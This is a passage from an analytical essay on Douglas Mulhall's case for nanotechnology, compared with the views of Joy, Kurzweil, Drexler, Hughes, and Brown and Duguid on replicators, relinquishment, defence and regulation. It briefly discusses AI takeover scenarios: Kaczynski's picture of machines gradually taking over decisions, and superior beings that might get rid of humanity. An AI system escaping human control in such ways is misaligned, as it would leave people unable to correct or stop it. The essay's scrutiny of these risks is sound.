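He looked for a target by asking what most leading causes of death have in common, what accompanies precancerous conditions, and what nearly everyone has by 70. His answers were inflammation, rapid cell division and calcification, the build-up of calcium phosphate in parts of the body where it does not belong. He argued that calcification caused the other two, because calcium phosphate crystals provoke inflammation and stimulate cells to divide. He suspected that nanobacteria, tiny particles that appeared to reproduce and build shells of this mineral, might cause the calcification.

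The reasoning was weak even before the biology was discredited. Almost every 70-year-old has the deposits, so they cannot by themselves explain why only some fall ill. Deposits common to many diseases may also be a result of those diseases. Mulhall answered this second objection with laboratory evidence that the crystals cause inflammation, and he acknowledged that some scientists doubted that nanobacteria existed.

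The doubters had the better evidence. In 2000 the microbiologist John Cisar's group found no DNA or RNA in the particles and suggested that a non-living process was producing crystals that spread on their own. In *Nanobacteria Are Mineralo Fetuin Complexes* (2008), another team analysed a strain from O. Kajander, whose group had first reported culturing nanobacteria, and concluded that the particles were combinations of mineral and fetuin, a blood protein. Young, Martel and colleagues (2009), in *Putative Nanobacteria Represent Physiological Remnants and Culture By-Products of Normal Calcium Homeostasis*, produced particles with the same shape and chemistry as the supposed organisms by adding mineral-forming ions to a culture medium containing blood serum. Some dispute remained, and Kutikhin, Yuzhalin and colleagues (2014), in *Calcifying nanoparticles*, still called the particles' nature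 obscure.

Calcium particles may still prove to contribute to disease. But Mulhall had hoped to attack a self-replicating agent at the source of many illnesses. The particles are a by-product of the body's normal handling of calcium, so doctors cannot eradicate them as they did smallpox.

### Early benefits as protection against a backlash

The disease plan had a political purpose too. Mulhall told his audience that something would "inevitably" go wrong with nanotechnology, and he wanted it to have saved lives before that happened. People would then acknowledge the mishap but remember the benefits and conclude the technology was worth the risk. He worried about newspaper coverage, including a *Financial Times* review of books on the posthuman future headlined "Eternal Life: The Most Dangerous Idea on Earth".

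This could work for accidents of ordinary size. People accept the rare side effects of vaccines partly because they know what the diseases did. But it protects the research rather than the public, because early benefits do nothing to prevent an accident, and gratitude for them might make voters slower to demand restrictions they need. Gratitude would also be useless after a runaway replicator if nobody survived. A campaign built on nanobacteria could also have caused the loss of confidence that Mulhall feared.

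By 2008 Mulhall thought nanoparticle products were going on sale before their risks were understood. Hundreds of them, including shirts and tyres, were already on the market when studies found that some long carbon nanotubes behave much like asbestos. Speakers at an Institute of Medicine workshop he attended in 2001 had already raised the possible side effects of nanoparticles. He accused industry leaders of playing down the danger and called the episode an "abject failure" of risk management.

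### Governing replicators

Neither Howe nor Publishers Weekly mentions any proposal for regulation in the book. Mulhall discussed regulation in a 2008 lecture, published as *Cryonic Enabling Technology and the Bioweapons Risk* (Mulhall, 2009). He argued that conventional policing fails against small groups whose work is hard to detect, and that treaties such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are a "slow-moving failure". In his view, nuclear weapons spread gradually, and people become complacent because no catastrophe alarms them.

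Calling the treaty a "failure" is harsh, since nine states had nuclear weapons in 2008, whereas President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Mulhall's comparison with self-replicating weapons is more persuasive. Governments exploded hundreds of nuclear bombs in the open air before they decided that this was a bad idea, and civilisation survived. But he said the first open-air test of an engineered virus could be catastrophic.

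Mulhall looked for remedies in the National Academies' *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had set up the committee behind the report because advances in biology, combined with fields such as nanotechnology, might create wholly new biological threats. The committee's recommendations included a free and open exchange of scientific information and attention to a broader range of threats. Two years later, Mulhall asked one of the study's coordinators what had come of it. She said the recommendation on openness was being actively considered but nobody had yet acted on it, and that many academic institutions had become more aware of the threat. He doubted openness could work at all, because dictatorships ignore the rules, national security depends on secrecy, companies hide their inventions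 until they can protect them, and people experimenting in their garages seldom want to discuss their work.

The only plan Mulhall endorsed came from his host, Martine Rothblatt, a biotechnology executive and the president of Terasem Movement. In 2005 she had proposed a treaty that would give one international organisation exclusive rights to self-replicating nanotechnology. The organisation, which she called IntelRep, would run competing laboratories on several continents and take part in global inspections. Member states would have to prosecute anyone who broke the monopoly and screen potential customers for signs of misuse. Mulhall said he had heard nothing better in the three years since. He urged the audience to act at once because, he said, a self-replicator was "very close now". That forecast has proved wrong, as has the date he predicted for assemblers.

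In a companion talk on the same day, however, Rothblatt (2010) proposed applying the Asilomar guidelines. Biologists drew these up in the 1970s for work with recombinant DNA, and they match the strictness of containment to the level of risk. She classed replicators for reviving frozen bodies as low-risk and said that experiments on them could begin without waiting for a new treaty. She reasoned partly that a machine intended for the human body would not be designed as a poison, but that offers little protection against a mistake.

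Mulhall's own objection to policing also applies to IntelRep. A state cannot prosecute a group it cannot find, and a dictatorship that ignores existing treaties could ignore this one. The organisation might still help by drawing legitimate researchers into supervised laboratories, leaving fewer people with the skills to work in secret. Mulhall did not rely on it completely, and also wanted contingencies for "catastrophic failure", including exoskeletons and "super immune systems" that individuals could use to protect themselves against engineered viruses.

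## Where Mulhall agrees and disagrees with Joy, Kurzweil and Drexler

In his 2008 lecture, Mulhall credited Drexler with pointing out that the same nanotechnology could do good or harm. He said that Joy's "famous article" and Kurzweil's replies had "added considerably to the field". He concluded from their debate that conventional policing fails, but he did not say who had won. His disagreements with the three men must therefore mostly be inferred from his case for going ahead and the remedies he endorsed later.

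### Joy's case for leaving some things unknown

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his alarm to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil, which persuaded him that thinking robots might arrive soon. He had spent much of his career on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst brings down the network. He thought that runaway copying by engineered organisms, nanobots and robots could do similar damage to the physical world, and that people would need only knowledge to misuse them.

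Joy's essay also includes an account of losing control that differs from Mulhall's. Joy found it in a book by Kurzweil and was dismayed to learn that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. In Kaczynski's account, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better than they do, until society is so complicated that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Nobody seizes power, whereas Mulhall's superior beings judge humanity and may get rid of it. Kaczynski's version is easier to believe because it requires neither hostility nor a mind as far above people as people are above monkeys.

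Joy proposed relinquishment, modeled on the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that invents them may end up arming its enemies. He knew enforcement would be hard. Inspectors would have to work in commercial laboratories and online on an unprecedented scale, companies would need new protection for their trade secrets, and scientists would need a code like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report colleagues.

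### Kurzweil's narrower limits

Kurzweil often defended Joy against people who thought the dangers were fanciful. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) recalls a Nobel laureate who said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a century at the pace of progress then, but he thought the pace was doubling every decade, so the work would take only 25 years. If the pace doubles smoothly, *T* years yield (10 / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/10) − 1) years' worth of progress at the original pace, which reaches 100 after about 30 years. His estimate pointed to 2026, and nobody has built the free-ranging replicators he and Joy discussed.

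He expected people to merge with their machines. Most intelligence would eventually be nonbiological, but it would grow out of human civilisation and remain part of it. People who chose to stay as they were would see superhuman intelligences as "transcendent servants" that met human needs with a trivial share of their powers.

Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that nanotechnology was the result of hundreds of separate efforts to make things smaller, not a single field that anyone could drop. He said that stopping them all would take a totalitarian government, and that an attempted ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people.

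Kurzweil did support what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His examples were the Foresight Institute's guideline against replicators that can copy themselves in a natural environment, and the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which each machine has to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. He then explained that someone could defeat the broadcast architecture by giving the machine enough memory to keep the instructions and breaking the encryption, as people had already done with music files. He concluded that any safeguard works only up to a certain level of sophistication, and that defenders have to keep improving their safeguards.

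Kurzweil said that he and Joy differed only over how broad relinquishment should be. By 2005 they had written a joint article in the *New York Times* condemning the online publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. The next year Joy's venture-capital firm announced a $200 million initiative to fund defences against pandemics and bioterrorism (mentioned in *How much do we need to know?*, Huang's 2006 interview with Joy for *New Scientist*). Kurzweil had asked Congress for just this kind of investment.

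### Drexler's shields and his change of emphasis

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected assemblers and advanced AI to reinforce each other, and he feared governments as well as accidents. A state with both technologies would no longer need its people as workers or soldiers, and could discard them. He thought a country that held back would only let others take the lead. He therefore wanted democracies to cooperate, keep experiments in sealed laboratories and release only assemblers with restricted abilities. He also proposed "active shields", nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells do germs.

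Five years later, Drexler was less worried about accidents. *Unbounding the Future*, which he wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, argues that molecular manufacturing does not require self-replicating machines, and that any replicators industry did use would need specific supplies, as cars do. The book proposes a design rule that no replicator should be able to use an abundant natural compound as fuel. An escaped replicator could then no more refuel itself in the wild than a car could run on tree sap.

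Chris Phoenix and Drexler developed the point in a 2004 paper, "Safe exponential manufacturing", which described factories whose molecular machinery could not move about or live off natural resources. They said governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous free-living replicator. The paper is less of a reversal than it looks, given what Drexler had written in 1991. In its notes of a conversation with him, Open Philanthropy (2015) likewise distinguishes the manufacturing capabilities discussed in *Engines* from those in his later technical book, *Nanosystems*.

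Drexler and his co-authors thought deliberate abuse was the greater danger. A country with molecular manufacturing might go from a working weapon prototype to mass production within days, so they proposed that rivals inspect one another through joint research programmes. They admitted this would be neither easy nor likely. Mark Gubrud was even more pessimistic. In a paper in the Foresight Institute's archives, he wrote that such arrangements would need unprecedented restraint and would tend to collapse if nations kept challenging one another.

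Mulhall was bolder than both Kurzweil and Drexler about replication. The nanobots in his Californian rescue, as Howe describes them, replicate in the open and break both the Foresight guideline and Drexler's design rule. Letting them replicate there may also be unnecessary. *Unbounding the Future* suggests that factories could make machines for outdoor work and spread them where people need them. Howe says the nanobots number in the trillions, and a trillion machines, each with the mass of a bacterium, would weigh about a gram. A factory could easily make that many. If the job needs vastly more, there is a stronger reason to use replication, but also more reason to fear it.

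### Can people give up a dangerous technology?

Mulhall's argument for going ahead implies that he rejected relinquishing whole fields. Yet the plan he endorsed in 2008, Rothblatt's treaty, would have taken self-replicating nanotechnology away from everyone except one international organisation. Joy describes a similar American proposal of 1946, to put nuclear weapons work under an international agency, as "a form of relinquishment". By that definition, Mulhall wanted nearly everyone to relinquish self-replicating nanotechnology. Unlike Joy, he wanted the international organisation to go on building it.

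The history of biological weapons supports part of Joy's case. The United States gave them up unilaterally and was arguably safer for it. But Hughes (2007) points out in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. The convention had no inspectors, so its failure shows why Joy was right to insist on verification, though governments may refuse to accept it.

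Hughes, who had spoken alongside Mulhall at the Vermont workshop, thought the threats were real but that bans would not work, because governments would not give up technologies with large peaceful uses and would need research on dangerous agents to develop vaccines and other defences. He wanted international agencies with the power to inspect, backed by economic sanctions and ultimately military force. Satellites would be used to detect the heat of runaway replicators. He also mentioned a proposal by the biologist George Church to fit DNA synthesisers with electronic locators, program them to refuse dangerous sequences and sell them only to approved laboratories.

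Mulhall's objection to policing applies here too, and Hughes largely conceded it, writing that inspectors can be deceived and that dangerous work now fits into very small buildings. For AI, he thought the idea of a "facility" was "completely irrelevant". That has turned out to be wrong, at least for now, because companies train the most capable models in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But anyone who obtains the file of a finished model can copy it, so regulators have a better chance of controlling a powerful AI before it exists than afterwards.

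In 2026 people are trying milder forms of restraint. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continued. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator able to block dangerous models, but none is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government demand limits on how fast capabilities grow.

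These measures would slow or license development without abandoning it, so they are closer to Hughes's position than to Joy's. Six weeks of restraint at one company is also a weak test of Vinge and Kurzweil's belief that competition makes restraint impossible. A pause of a year or more by rival companies in several countries, verified by inspectors, would be a much better test.

### Machines or enhanced humans?

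Mulhall said in 2005 that he feared both, and here he is closer to Joy than to Kurzweil. Joy doubted that people who moved their minds into machines would still be human in any sense we understand. He also warned that genetic engineering could divide humanity into unequal species and so undermine the equality on which democracy rests. This is much like Mulhall's worry about a "second rung". Kurzweil expected the new minds to serve and look after the people left on that rung, but he gave little reason for this beyond the minds' human origins.

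Kurzweil's view depends heavily on the order of events. If people merge with machines as the machines improve, the machines need never surpass them as a separate group. So far, AI is well ahead of brain implants. AI models outperform most people at many kinds of mental work, while implants mainly restore lost abilities such as hearing or speech. If that continues, everyone will at first rank below the machines, including those who would have paid for enhancement.

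Part of his prediction could still come true if people merge with AI in a looser sense, by working closely with it. Chess is a discouraging precedent, because teams of a human and a computer once beat the best computers playing alone, but the human now adds little. Repeating the comparison in science, engineering and government as the models improve would show whether people remain useful partners or only slow the machines down.

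### Can defence keep pace with attack?

Joy thought Drexler's shield could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. He also doubted that anyone could build adequate shields in time. Kurzweil replied that nobody would give up their immune system just because autoimmune diseases exist. This is a good but incomplete answer, because natural immune systems evolved while countless animals with worse ones died, and we have only one biosphere in which to test a shield.

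Kurzweil's main evidence was the history of computer viruses. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but programmers kept them to a nuisance without regulation or a central plan. He argued that deadlier replicators would provoke a much stronger response. They probably would, but perhaps only after the first attack. The comparison is also limited because users can wipe an infected computer and start again.

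Mulhall adopted ideas from each side. In 2003 he cited Kurzweil's idea of a technological ecology that would produce its own counterbalances. By 2008 he wanted protection for individuals in case everything else failed, which suggests he had become less confident.

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid thought the whole debate left out society. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accuse Joy of tunnel vision, meaning that he projected a technology forward as if nothing around it would change. They recall a physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon power homes and cars, and experts who in 1974 still expected 4,000 American nuclear power plants by 2000. The actual number was about 100, because of protest, cost and regulation.

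They applied the same reasoning to replication. An organism or machine can copy itself only where conditions suit it, and people can often change those conditions. Public health officials did this through sanitation and by tracking infectious disease. An Australasian seaweed spread rapidly off France and California because it had found a suitable habitat without predators, but humans can organise against a replicator in a way that the other seaweeds could not. New replicators would also start out weak and dependent on their laboratories, which would give people time to act.

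This argument works well against accidental grey goo and fits Drexler's later view. It is less convincing against an attacker who chooses the conditions, or against a superintelligence that can also organise. Brown and Duguid dismissed the second possibility because they thought computers were almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's learning and language. That was reasonable in 2001, but it is no longer true. They also quoted a supporter of genetically modified food who declared the business dead after public protests. Farmers now grow such crops on roughly 200 million hectares, so social resistance is also hard to extrapolate.

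Mulhall only partly accounts for how society would react to new technology. He plans to win public support with early medical benefits, but when he claims that humans would have no influence over superior beings, he overlooks the years in which people build and regulate them.

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best recent guide to how defence against engineered viruses would probably go. Scientists designed a vaccine within days of seeing the genome, but trials, approval and manufacture took most of a year, and about 15 million more people than usual had died by the end of 2021. Kurzweil had warned of this delay when he complained that defenders, unlike bioterrorists, have to satisfy regulators. Defence keeps pace only if people can detect a threat and deploy a remedy before the threat spreads too far. Governments could measure how long this takes in regular exercises, and they would learn more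 from that than from any analogy with computers.

### Do natural disasters change the balance?

Mulhall's most distinctive contribution to the argument is his claim that natural disasters are a reason to keep developing technology. Joy weighs the dangers of technology against the comforts and cures it promises, and says that people can do without some of these benefits. He hardly considers that restraint might leave people exposed to natural disasters. Kurzweil emphasises the harm that restraint would do, but his examples are mainly disease and poverty. Hughes comes closest to Mulhall, listing earthquakes, floods and asteroids among the reasons to continue. He says that over decades renouncing technology might be more dangerous than pursuing it.

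Hughes also tells a story in which someone weighs one catastrophe against another, as Mulhall does. Before the first atomic test, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton about the fear that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Compton thought it would be better to lose the war to the Nazis than to accept a risk of three in a million or more. Unlike Mulhall, he put a number on the risk he would accept.

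Howe objected that the natural danger barely changes from year to year, while the danger from technology is growing at an accelerating rate. He thought Mulhall's case mattered only if people roughly like today's were still in charge in the very distant future, which he considered unlikely.

Howe's point about timing matters more than he suggested. By the limit used earlier, the risk of a natural event ending humanity is at most about 1 in 870 per century. Waiting fifty years for safer machines would therefore add a risk of at most about 1 in 1,700, and might reduce the danger from the machines by much more. But if humanity gave up the technology for ever, the natural risk would keep accumulating until something eventually killed everyone. Mulhall's argument is therefore strong against permanent relinquishment but weak against delay. The main argument against delay has to be Kurzweil's, that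 new medicines would save people in the meantime.
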